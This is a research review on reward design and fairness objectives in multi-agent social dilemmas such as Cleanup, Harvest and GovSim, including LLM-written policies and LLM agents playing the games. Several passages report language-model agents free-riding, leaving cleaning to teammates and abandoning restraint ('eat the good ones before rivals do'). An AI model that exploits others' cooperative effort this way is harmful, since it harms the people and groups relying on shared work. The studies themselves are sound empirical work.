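The title of Song and colleagues' paper refers to an older dispute. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximize reward, meaning a single number. They imagined an agent that gets a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect pebbles very well, the agent might have to learn about tides, invent tools and persuade people to help.

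Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that most decisions involve conflicting aims and that designers should give each aim its own number. They also found the pebble example alarming, because an agent that pursues one simple quantity without limit might harm everyone else in the process.

The dispute involves both the claim that a single number can define what an agent should achieve and the claim that it is an efficient way to teach the agent how to achieve it. These claims are easy to confuse.

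Vamplew and colleagues point out that defining a goal as a weighted sum of several aims can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies give two agents returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). No weighting makes (4, 4) the best, though many people would choose it. If the weights sum to 1, (4, 4) always scores 4, while at least one of the other policies scores 5 or more. The problem comes from adding the returns, because scoring each policy by its lower return also produces a single number and favours (4, 4).

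Strict priorities are harder to express. A designer may want any improvement in safety, however small, to outweigh any improvement in output. No single number can rank all outcomes this way if safety and output both vary continuously, though a large enough weight on safety works if there are only finitely many possible scores. Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping separate numbers. An agent that has learned about each aim separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, and people can see which trade-off it made.

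The two sides disagree less about learning. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward is sufficient for an agent to acquire knowledge, but they think more signals may make learning more efficient. In their example, an animal that enjoys the taste of a nutrient gets an immediate reward for eating it, long before its health improves.

Feedback aliasing is a problem with how well the reward teaches the model. In the example with ten agents, the total return defines the goal, since five cleaners give the highest total, but it doesn't indicate whether to use more or fewer cleaners. Gallego asked only for reward in both versions of the prompt, so even a large and reliable gain from adding the metrics would not show that a scalar reward had failed to define the goal.

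*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under suitable assumptions, learning from language feedback is never harder than learning from reward, and that in some environments it is exponentially more efficient. For example, a learner guessing a password of ten binary digits may need 1,024 guesses if it is told only whether each guess is right, but at most two if it is told which digits are wrong. Social metrics are much less specific than this, but even a rough hint about direction can be valuable for the same reason.

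### Richer feedback in coding, maths and other tasks

Much of the recent evidence comes from training language models on tasks with a clear measure of success. These studies usually use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) as the baseline, a reinforcement learning method that compares the scores of several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with the prompt optimizer of the same name, which Gallego later used as a baseline. Before rewriting the instructions, GEPA's language model reads records of earlier attempts and comments from the grader, such as compiler errors. On six tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, the average score was 45.2 before any optimization, 48.9 with GRPO and 54.9 with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used fewer than 4,000 on average. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025,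 a set of competition maths problems, with 38 to GEPA's 32.

These results favour learning from text, but some of the gap could arise because GEPA changes the prompt while GRPO changes the model's weights. The results also affect how to interpret Gallego's baseline, which showed GEPA only the reward and so removed the information that GEPA's designers credit for its efficiency.

A better-controlled comparison comes from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Their method works as follows:

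1. The model attempts a programming problem several times.
2. For a failed attempt, it receives the error message or failed test, or a correct solution if another of its attempts succeeded.
3. With this information in its prompt, the same model goes back over the failed attempt and estimates how likely each word would be in hindsight.
4. Training moves the original model towards those estimates.

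Qwen3-8B scored 48.8 per cent with this method and 41.2 per cent with GRPO on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The method matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts.

Another version of the method averages all the word-by-word corrections into one number per attempt, so the learning algorithm receives no more numbers than under GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, though by less than the full method. A learner can therefore learn more effectively from a single number when that number is computed from richer information, which is also the idea behind adding a well-chosen social term to an agent's reward.

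Error messages accounted for only part of the gain. After 60 training steps, the model scored 39.9 per cent with error messages alone, 42.6 with its own correct solutions alone and 48.3 with both. Finding a correct solution requires only knowing which attempts passed, and GRPO has that information too, so some of the improvement must come from making better use of the scalar reward. More information could hurt, since adding the model's failed attempt to the hindsight prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5 per cent. The method also needs a capable model, as it did worse than GRPO with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

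A model can also use feedback without learning much from it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, gave a model a critique after its first answer and let it try again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers improved the second but hardly helped the first. They got better first answers by training the model to produce its corrected answer without seeing the critique, or to predict the critique itself. Policy synthesis avoids this problem because any correction stays in the code.

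*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) explains that methods for learning from hindsight train a model to imitate a better-informed version of itself instead of maximizing the reward directly. This works only if the informed version is better at earning the reward. In the example with ten agents, an informed version that was given an equality of 0.47 and tried to raise it would not meet this condition.

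The closest parallel to Gallego's experiment is *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), in which a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, wrote and improved harnesses for classifying texts. A harness is the program around a language model that controls what information the model sees. As in policy synthesis, the agent's weights stayed fixed. The agent always saw earlier programs and their scores, and in some conditions it also saw summaries written by a language model or full records of what each program had done. *MoMHa* (2026) reports a similar comparison on synthetic text-classification tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting programs in per cent.

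| What the agent saw | Lee and colleagues, median | Lee and colleagues, best | *MoMHa*, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| Full records | 50.0 | 56.7 | 57.0 |

Summaries did not improve the best program in either study, but full records raised its accuracy by about 15 points. Both papers suggest that summaries leave out the details needed to find the cause of a failure.

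Gallego's four metrics are also summaries. Software computes them, so they can't contain a language model's misreadings, but they omit which agent did what and when. A full record of a Cleanup episode would show harvesters waiting for apples when too few agents clean, and apples left unpicked when too many do, even if the agents rotated the work.

Full records can be far too long for one prompt, so Lee and colleagues stored them in files that the coding agent could search. In their most demanding task, the agent read a median of 82 files before each new proposal.

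## Choosing the objective: total return or the worst-off agent

When a language model is given an equality score but told to maximize reward, a program with a terrible equality score is not penalized. A researcher can go further and select on a measure, keeping the versions that score well and discarding the rest. Gallego's May 2026 study *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* did this, using efficiency as the objective in some runs and the lowest return in the group in others.

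The second objective, maximin, gives absolute priority to the worst-off agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, economists began to take it seriously partly because of the philosopher John Rawls, although his principle concerns basic goods rather than utility. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) places both objectives in one family, which ranges from the total return to the lowest return. The sum of the logarithms of the returns, called proportional fairness, lies between them. If two agents can have returns of (12, 4) or (5, 5), the total and the sum of logarithms both favour (12, 4), while maximin favours (5, 5) because its lowest return is 5 rather than 4.

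### A coding agent that rewrites the system

The study put a second loop around the policy-writing loop from March. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the source code of the policy-writing system. In each round it did the following:

1. It read the best version of the system so far, the game's code and a record of earlier changes with their scores.
2. It edited the prompt, the feedback, the helper functions or settings such as the number of revisions.
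3. It ran the edited system, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and revised a program for all the agents in the game.
4. It scored the finished program by the chosen objective, on episodes that the policy-writing model had not received feedback on.
5. It kept the edit if the score beat the previous best by any margin, and otherwise undid it.

The coding agent could not change the game, the scoring or the safety checks. Gallego lists the reliance on these fixed parts as a limitation of the study, because they took careful engineering and the method may not work without them.

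Eight of the twelve runs used Cleanup with ten agents, two for each combination of model and objective. The other four used Gathering with four agents and only the efficiency objective.

Keeping whichever program scores higher can favor lucky scores as well as good edits. To check for this, Gallego averaged the scores of all the programs written in each round, including those the system did not select. In Cleanup this average rose to between 2.5 and 3.0, compared with 3.1 to 3.2 for the selected programs, so most of the improvement was probably not due to luck.

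### The worst-off agent in Cleanup

Each row of the table is an average of two runs.

| Policy-writing model | Objective | Efficiency | Equality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Maximin | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maximin | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini, switching to maximin lowered the average return by 4 points per episode, to 316, and raised the worst-off agent's return by 501. That left the worst-off agent only 26 points below the average. With Sonnet, the switch raised the worst-off agent's return by 375 points but reduced efficiency by 18 per cent.

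With Gemini, selecting for efficiency raised the group's total return by two thirds compared with the unmodified system, but the worst-off agent's loss grew from 159 to 211 points.

The objective also mattered when only the prompt could change. In the programs that the prompt optimizer GEPA produced with Gemini, the worst-off agent lost 149 points under the efficiency objective and gained 143 under maximin. With Sonnet, the worst-off agent lost about 150 points or more under both objectives.

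### Fixed cleaners and a rota

Gemini's best program under the efficiency objective chooses cleaners by their number. The dirtier the river, the more agents it sends:

| Waste level | Agents that clean |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent or less | 0 and 1 |
| Over 5 per cent | 0 to 2 |
| Over 15 per cent | 0 to 4 |
| Over 25 per cent | 0 to 6 |
| Over 35 per cent | All ten |

Agents 0 and 1 are assigned to cleaning for the whole episode and never pick apples. In this run, the worst-off agent finished with a return of −182, which is what an agent would get by firing the cleaning beam 182 times and eating no apples. The group as a whole did very well, with an efficiency of 3.25.

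Gemini's best program under maximin uses duty rotation instead. It divides the episode into shifts of 50 steps and gives each agent a role from 0 to 9:

role = remainder of (agent number + completed shifts) ÷ 10

Agents with roles 1, 4 and 8 clean, and the other seven pick apples. In the first shift no shifts have been completed, so agents 1, 4 and 8 clean. In the second, every role number goes up by one. Agent 0 now has role 1, agent 3 has role 4 and agent 7 has role 8, so those three take over. The first ten shifts run as follows:

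| Shift | Cleaners | Shift | Cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 8 | 6 | 3, 6, 9 |
| 2 | 0, 3, 7 | 7 | 2, 5, 8 |
| 3 | 2, 6, 9 | 8 | 1, 4, 7 |
| 4 | 1, 5, 8 | 9 | 0, 3, 6 |
| 5 | 0, 4, 7 | 10 | 2, 5, 9 |

Every agent appears three times. The schedule then repeats, so in 1,000 steps each agent cleans for six shifts and picks apples for fourteen.

Suppose that in each shift a cleaner loses 10 points and a picker eats 25 apples worth one point each. After 20 shifts with three permanent cleaners, the cleaners each have −200 points and the other seven agents each have 500, for a total of 2,900 and an equality of 0.49. With the rota, each agent picks for 14 shifts and cleans for 6, earning 14 × 25 − 6 × 10 = 290 points. The total is again 2,900, but equality is 1. The results from these invented figures are close to the measured ones.

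The example leaves out walking time. At every change of shift, three agents go to the river and three come back. If each walk took ten steps, the group would lose 60 of its 500 agent-steps per shift, or 12 per cent. Gemini's program keeps the walks short by ordering the roles by location. As an agent's role number rises, its picking area moves gradually from one edge of the orchard to the other, and each cleaning role covers a stretch of river near the areas the agent picks just before and after cleaning.

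### Two solutions from Sonnet

One of Sonnet's two maximin runs also led to a rota, with two agents cleaning at a time and everyone cleaning if waste reaches 40 per cent. Each agent gets the same number of scheduled turns, but the worst-off agent earned 154 points when the average was 293, perhaps because an agent's turn can come when apples are plentiful.

The other run produced a program in which all ten agents do the same job at the same time, so it needs no schedule. They start cleaning when waste rises above 22 per cent and go back to picking when it falls below 8 per cent.

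In this run the worst-off agent earned 200 points, but the averages in the results imply an efficiency of only about 2.2, compared with 2.93 for the rota. Most of Sonnet's loss of efficiency under maximin therefore came from the synchronized program, which leaves the orchard empty whenever the agents clean. Gallego attributes the loss to Sonnet's difficulty with complex coordination, which may be why a simpler scheme won in this run.

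Under maximin, which compares only the lowest return, the synchronized program is better than the rota. Its lowest return is 46 points higher, although the group earns roughly 700 points less in total.

### Taking turns without a central program

In the reputation study, Hughes and colleagues found that people also took turns cleaning the river, and did so more when they could see who had cleaned. Groups that took turns more also earned more. Their trained agents showed the same pattern. Neither people nor agents relied on dividing the river into territories, which the researchers think is harder to discover by chance. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, a player there who sees this soon finds fewer apples, and so can learn when to go and clean.

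The program Gemini wrote doesn't need such a cue, because it reads a shared clock and controls every agent. Gallego acknowledges that these schemes exploit a small grid world with fully visible states and short episodes, and may not transfer to more realistic settings.

An agent with its own owner might also skip its turn to clean. In the worked example, if the others kept the river clean, a cleaner that stayed in the orchard for one shift could eat up to 25 apples and save 10 points, a gain of up to 35 points. A rota doesn't remove that temptation, but it gives every owner a reason to take part, whereas the owner of a permanent cleaner would do better to withdraw.

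### How the coding agent pursued each objective

Under maximin, the coding agent selected programs by a different score and also changed what the policy-writing model was told. In one run with Gemini, it expanded the prompt from 165 lines to 325, told the model to maximize the lowest return and supplied the formula for the rota almost exactly as Gemini later used it. It also added a "FAIRNESS ALERT" that appeared in the feedback whenever the worst-off agent had lost points. The model therefore had both a new instruction and new information, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

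Gallego accepts that a model given a rota template will probably write a rota. The comparison between objectives is more informative. In Cleanup, the coding agent introduced an explicit fairness mechanism in all four maximin runs and in none of the four efficiency runs. If the objective had made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 70 times.

The coding agent's instructions were the same in every run except for the names of the game and the main metric. They suggested assigning roles but did not mention rotation. They also defined maximin and described a just policy as one that helps the worst-off, so the coding agent did not have to infer the aim from scores alone. The main limitation Gallego states is that every run used the same coding model. Other models might find different solutions or fail to find the rotation.

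### Why Gathering needed no fairness objective

In Gathering, selecting for efficiency alone gave an average equality of 0.98 with Gemini and 0.96 with Sonnet. The worst-off of the four agents earned 582 points with Gemini, where the average was about 620, and 576 with Sonnet, where the average was about 630.

In Gathering, no agent has to work without reward. The group collects the most apples when every agent is picking and none is fighting, and an agent that keeps picking also does well itself. The best programs again use territories, but now send each agent to the apple it can collect soonest. For example, an agent goes to a ripe apple six steps away before one that is three steps away but won't regrow for eight steps.

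Gallego generalizes from this that dilemmas of provision need a designed fairness mechanism, while in dilemmas of restraint efficiency brings fairness without one. Two games are weak evidence for this rule, especially since one had ten agents and the other four. Fairness could also fail in a game of restraint with an uneven map. If one territory had three times as many apples as the others, the most efficient plan might keep a single agent there for the whole episode.

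Equality can also reduce the total return more than it did with Gemini in Cleanup. The price of fairness is the share of the total that a group gives up for a fair outcome. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) notes that, in the worst case, this share can approach the whole total as the number of agents grows. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) derives the exact limits on this share for groups in which some members could achieve more than others.

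Suppose that nine agents each pick ten apples an hour, a tenth agent picks one, and the group has 19 hours of picking time to divide. Maximin gives the slow agent ten hours and each of the others one, so everyone gets ten apples and the total is 100. Giving all the time to the fast agents would yield 190. But the agents in Cleanup have identical abilities, so one can take over another's job with little loss beyond the time spent walking there.

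### When feedback and hints made programs worse

The twelve runs contained 100 evaluations, of which 7 measured an unmodified system, 47 led the coding agent to keep a change and 46 led it to discard one. Gallego sorted the discarded changes by apparent cause:

| Apparent cause | Changes |
|---|---|
| No specific cause identified | 20 |
| Extra revisions spoiled a working program | 11 |
| Hints or examples were too detailed or restrictive | 8 |
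| Feedback was overloaded | 4 |
| Deliberate rerun to measure noise | 3 |

The overloaded feedback included the detailed per-player figures mentioned earlier. When examples were too detailed, the policy-writing model tended to copy them, and the copies failed in new episodes. These diagnoses are plausible but untested, since they rest on the coding agent's notes and the pattern of scores.

All four cases of overload came from efficiency runs in Cleanup. The category includes warnings not to spoil a good program, but such warnings also appeared among the strategies in five of the eight Cleanup runs, so they seem to have helped in some cases and hurt in others. One version that the coding agent kept included an instruction for the model to make at most one small change once efficiency had reached 2.5.

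Shorter feedback isn't reliably better, either. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026), language models revised programs for optimization problems after reading the result, run time and any error message for each test case. With one revision method, the next attempt fully repaired 52 per cent of partly failing programs. This fell to 41 per cent when only the error messages were removed, and to 36 per cent when the feedback contained just a total score and the number of valid cases. Final scores also dropped with each reduction in feedback, but by too little to rule out chance.

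An error message identifies a fault but leaves the model to work out the fix. Many of the additions that failed in Gallego's study instead prescribed a strategy, which may be why extra text had such different effects.

### Maximin with a weaker model

Gallego also tried Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model whose weights Google has released. Its first Cleanup program, written with the unmodified system, cleaned constantly and lost every agent 1,000 points. The coding agent then improved the system in one run for each objective:

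| Objective | Efficiency | Equality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.87 | −1.11 | −371 |
| Maximin | 1.71 | 0.94 | 137 |

Selecting for the worst-off agent gave almost twice the efficiency of selecting for efficiency. Gallego suggests fairness may be the better target for weak models, because it leads the coding agent towards rotas and assigned picking areas, which also raise total return.

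With one run per objective, maximin would come out ahead half the time even if the two were equally good. The gap of 0.84 is also smaller than the difference between GEPA's two maximin runs with Gemini, which had efficiencies of about 0.76 and 2.76 under the same settings. Their average of 1.76 was higher than the 1.34 that GEPA reached when it optimized efficiency. With Sonnet, however, GEPA's efficiency was −0.63 when it optimized maximin and 1.04 when it optimized efficiency.

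If the effect is real, the maximin objective helped the coding agent find a program that is also better by the efficiency objective. The maximin program scores 1.71 on efficiency, against 0.87 for the program from the efficiency run, so the agent would have kept it in that run too if it had found it. A negative lowest return may make such a program easier to find because it points to a specific fault, which is that an agent is cleaning and getting nothing for it. One test would be to start an efficiency run from the system that the maximin run produced and see whether its score holds.

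A similar reversal appears in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* trained seven agents in Cleanup to maximize either their total return or the sum of the logarithms of their returns. The first group ate about 40 apples per episode and the second about 120. Only two agents in the first group learned to pick apples, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of assigning credit under a shared reward. The episodes lasted only 100 steps, and the paper suggests that newer algorithms might do better at maximizing the total. The logarithmic objective would need to be changed for Gallego's version of Cleanup, where agents can finish with negative returns.

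## Language models that play the game themselves

Gallego's programs controlled every agent in the game, so free riding had no advantage. The dilemma returns when each agent is a separate copy of a language model that chooses its own moves and is scored only on its own apples.

Researchers have tried to make such agents cooperate in three ways. They can give an agent more information, such as what the other players did in the last round. They can instruct it to value something other than its own score. Or they can fine-tune the model, so that it plays differently even with the same prompt. A single sentence in a prompt can both inform and instruct an agent, which makes some of the best-known results hard to interpret.

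### Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules

OpenSocialJax, which Guo and colleagues released in October 2026, changes the rules of Cleanup and Harvest from one episode to the next. In its version of Cleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Agents must lighten dark waste in two stages before clearing it, and each stage needs the right tool. An agent makes a tool by picking up two parts in the correct order. Seven of the 16 possible sequences work, and shuffling their effects gives about 58 million sets of rules. In its version of Harvest, apples ripen in three stages, and hidden rules set how much each colour of apple is worth at each stage and how fast its tree recovers.

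The map and rules stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps, so agents can use what they learned in earlier trials. Each agent sees only a small area around it, cannot talk to the others and never learns their scores. Software records the rules the agent has discovered. The agent keeps its own notes on how to play, which it condenses into a few lessons after each trial. According to the instructions, cleaning helps everyone, but only the apples an agent eats count for its score.

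Every model played three episodes of each game in a team of five copies. The table shows the results for Harvest. The last column divides the return by the points per apple, so it is approximate.

| Model | Return per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 13 |
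| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 14 |

Claude's agents each ate only two or three more apples than the others did. At least half of their lead in returns came from eating apples at the most valuable stage, so the returns overstate how well Claude conserved the orchard. Its orchards lasted much longer than any other team's, but they lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later trials. From the third trial on, nearly all of Claude's agents concluded that restraint was pointless. One agent, whose rivals were copies of the same model, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

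Guo and colleagues measured how widely the agents in a Cleanup team shared the cleaning. Their measure was 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste cleared, so it equals 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. It fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning the tools. A fall could simply mean that agents were specializing, so the researchers also checked the total amount of cleaning. The total stayed high for Claude and Gemma, whose returns held up. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek and the two GPT models cleaned less in later trials and earned lower returns.

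Claude had the highest return in both games, and its returns were among the most evenly distributed. In Cleanup, GPT-6-Sol's returns were just as even but much lower. The models with the lowest returns had the most unequal distributions, although the Gini coefficient is unreliable when a team eats few apples.

### Why the agents stopped cleaning

Guo and colleagues suggest that agents free-ride partly because they see only their own apples. An agent that picks apples while others clean does well in that trial, may attribute its success to harvesting, and harvests again. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples without going near the river, while a teammate spent 114 steps there, cleared 49 patches of waste and ate nothing.

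The agents' notes support only part of this explanation. A GPT-6-Sol agent wrote that harvesting "while others cleaned" had earned it 44 apples, compared with 12 in the previous trial. Another listed the teammates who had treated the waste and decided to let them do most of the cleaning. These agents knew that the apples depended on cleaning. Since only its own apples counted for each agent, leaving the cleaning to others was reasonable, at least until too many agents did the same.

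A researcher could test whether missing information contributes by showing agents the team's total without changing their objective. Guo and colleagues did not try this. They instead told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. In both games, five group-minded agents earned more on average than five selfish ones. But individual agents still had an incentive to be selfish. In Harvest, a selfish agent earned more than a group-minded one no matter how many of the others were group-minded. In Cleanup, a selfish agent among four group-minded ones earned more than it would have if it had been group-minded too.

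The researchers also formed teams of five different models. In Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning after noticing that some teammates had almost stopped. The team ate more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude's own return was far lower than when it played with copies of itself. In Harvest, Claude stopped limiting its picking, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others", and the orchard died as early as it did under the weaker models. One agent can clean the river for the whole team in Cleanup, but it can't stop the other four from picking apples in Harvest. None of the eight models fully resolved either dilemma.

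### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

An influential earlier attempt to prompt language models to show restraint used GovSim, a simulation of shared resources introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then the catches become public and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. Starting from a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it collapses.

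The instructions described the rules without encouraging either greed or cooperation. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, but it kept the resource going for all 12 months in only 53 per cent of runs. Many weaker models destroyed it in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues then added a statement to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. They based this on universalization, the moral test that asks what would happen if everybody did the same. Resources lasted four months longer on average, and the average total gain rose by 29 units.

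The statement gives the agent the sustainable limit but doesn't instruct it to be fair. The models needed this information, because when asked to choose a harvest on their own, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Models that were better at calculating the limit also kept the resource alive for longer. The improvement may therefore come more from arithmetic than from moral reasoning. A prompt that gave the limit without mentioning what everyone else might do would help to separate the two.

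In another experiment, the researchers did change an agent's values by adding a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent and equality from 0.94 to 0.72. In some runs the others talked the newcomer into taking less. In general, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 per cent more. The agents in OpenSocialJax couldn't talk to each other, which may have made cooperation harder.

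More recent prompts tell agents how to think about the situation. *Theory of Scene* (2026) has agents work out whether their roles overlap and whether they are competing for the same thing, which is an instruction about reasoning rather than values. In its example from GovSim, each of the five agents independently takes 10 tons from a full lake, exactly the sustainable amount, but one example doesn't show how often the prompt works. Moral framing alone seems weaker. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context, and often failed to act on it when doing so lost them points.

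### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

Several studies in 2025 found that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less than other models. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally, so when all seven agents were in one pool, a contributor got back only 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

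The experiment compared what different models do by default, with no goal in the prompts and no extra signal. In the table, free riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
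| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |

The reasoning models, in the lower five rows, gave less on average. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, and at low and medium effort it rarely free-rode. It mostly gave a fixed, moderate amount. The o1 models free-rode most clearly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also found that o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o and was less willing to punish defectors. In mixed groups of four, o1 lowered everyone's cooperation.

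Later evidence makes reasoning look less important. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

Tewolde and colleagues, however, instructed every model to maximize its own points, which in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma means defecting. A model that cooperates anyway is ignoring its instructions or misjudging the game, so its cooperation is poor evidence of good values. These results show that current models competently follow a selfish objective when given one, whereas o1-mini's free riding occurred without an assigned goal.

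In OpenSocialJax, where agents also played for their own score, Claude used reasoning and was the most cooperative model overall, while DeepSeek ran without reasoning and cut back its cleaning. This doesn't fit a simple rule that more reasoning means more free riding, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning caused the difference.

### Seeing what the others did

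In the reputation experiment, human players cleaned the river more when everyone's cleaning was visible. The same information can have the opposite effect on language models. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B play six games of 20 rounds each. By default, each agent knew its own history and a brief summary of the group's last result. They then added between 0 and 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. They kept the payoffs and instructions the same, so the experiment tested only the effect of information.

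In the public goods game, the group earned most with no links. Agents tended to copy the actions they saw, and free riding spread. More links helped or made no difference in the three games where the tempting choice for an individual was also good for the group. The arrangement of the links also mattered. In the games where the tempting choice hurt the group, the worst arrangement of 40 links split the agents into two tight clusters, where harmful behavior could take hold.

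The models probably differed from people partly because the human players knew others could see them and had a reputation to protect. The models' prompts differed only in what an agent could observe, so the agent could imitate what it saw but had no added reason to behave well. The model is also small, and a stronger one might draw better conclusions from the same record.

Tewolde and colleagues tested reputation more directly. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without any help. When they changed partners every round but could see each new partner's recent actions, the average was 0.32. When they could also see the histories of the partner's earlier partners, which in theory helps an agent tell a justified defection from a selfish one, the average fell to 0.23, though the margins of error overlap. The models cooperated less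 with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history yet.

Repeated play with the same partner reached 0.59. Contracts, in which players agree to pay one another for certain actions, reached 0.80. A contract changes the payoffs, so a model playing only for its own points has a direct reason to cooperate, whereas a reputation works only if future partners respond to it sensibly.

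### When reputation is part of the reward

*Gossip Agents*, the October 2026 study by Wu and Silva, closes that gap by rewarding agents for their reputation. Its agents are ordinary reinforcement learners rather than language models, but the feedback comes from other agents, and the design shows how information and reward can become hard to separate.

In its version of Harvest, an agent lowers its opinion of another agent that eats one of the last two apples in view, and raises its opinion of one that stands next to such an apple without eating it. If no apples are left in view, it lowers its opinion of everyone nearby. Shooting an agent with a good reputation also counts as bad behaviour, but shooting one with a bad reputation does not. Agents average their opinions with those of others within a set distance and observe the resulting opinions. At every step, each agent's reputation, between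 −1 and 1, is added to its reward.

This bonus is large, since an agent with a reputation of 0.5 gains as much from it in two steps as from eating an apple. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, it practically removes the dilemma. Without the bonus, mutual cooperation earns 2 points and exploiting a cooperator earns 3. With it, a steady cooperator in a cooperative group has a reputation close to 1 and earns about 3 in total, while a steady defector has a reputation close to −1 and earns about 2. Agents cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, and how far gossip travelled made little difference.

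Gossip mattered more in Harvest, but most of the gain came without it. Agents that relied only on their own observations collected more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 for agents without reputations. Sharing opinions raised this number further and made the harvest more sustainable. But equality fell when opinions reached the whole population. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover. Limiting gossip to nearby agents kept most of the benefit without reducing equality. These results assume honest gossip, and the study has no condition in which agents see reputations but earn no reward from them.

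### Fine-tuning on moral choices

Fine-tuning can build a social objective into a language model itself. Tennant and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models towards moral decisions. A moral reward can depend on outcomes, like the altruistic rewards described earlier, or on actions. For example, an action-based reward can penalize a player for defecting against someone who has just cooperated, while leaving the player free to retaliate against someone who has just defected.

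*MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a chosen ethical theory. On unfamiliar dilemmas, the model's score for agreement with duty-based ethics rose by 0.45 to 0.66. Each dilemma was a single hypothetical decision, with no other player who could exploit the model's ethical choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o without rewards, using examples of the best choices for a selfish player and for a moral one in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. The moral player follows an economic model called *homo moralis*, which gives weight to what would happen if the other player acted the same way, much like the GovSim prompt.

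### Training on points

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning in three repeated two-player games (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*). When the reward was each player's own points, every model they tried became greedy, even those that started out fairly cooperative.

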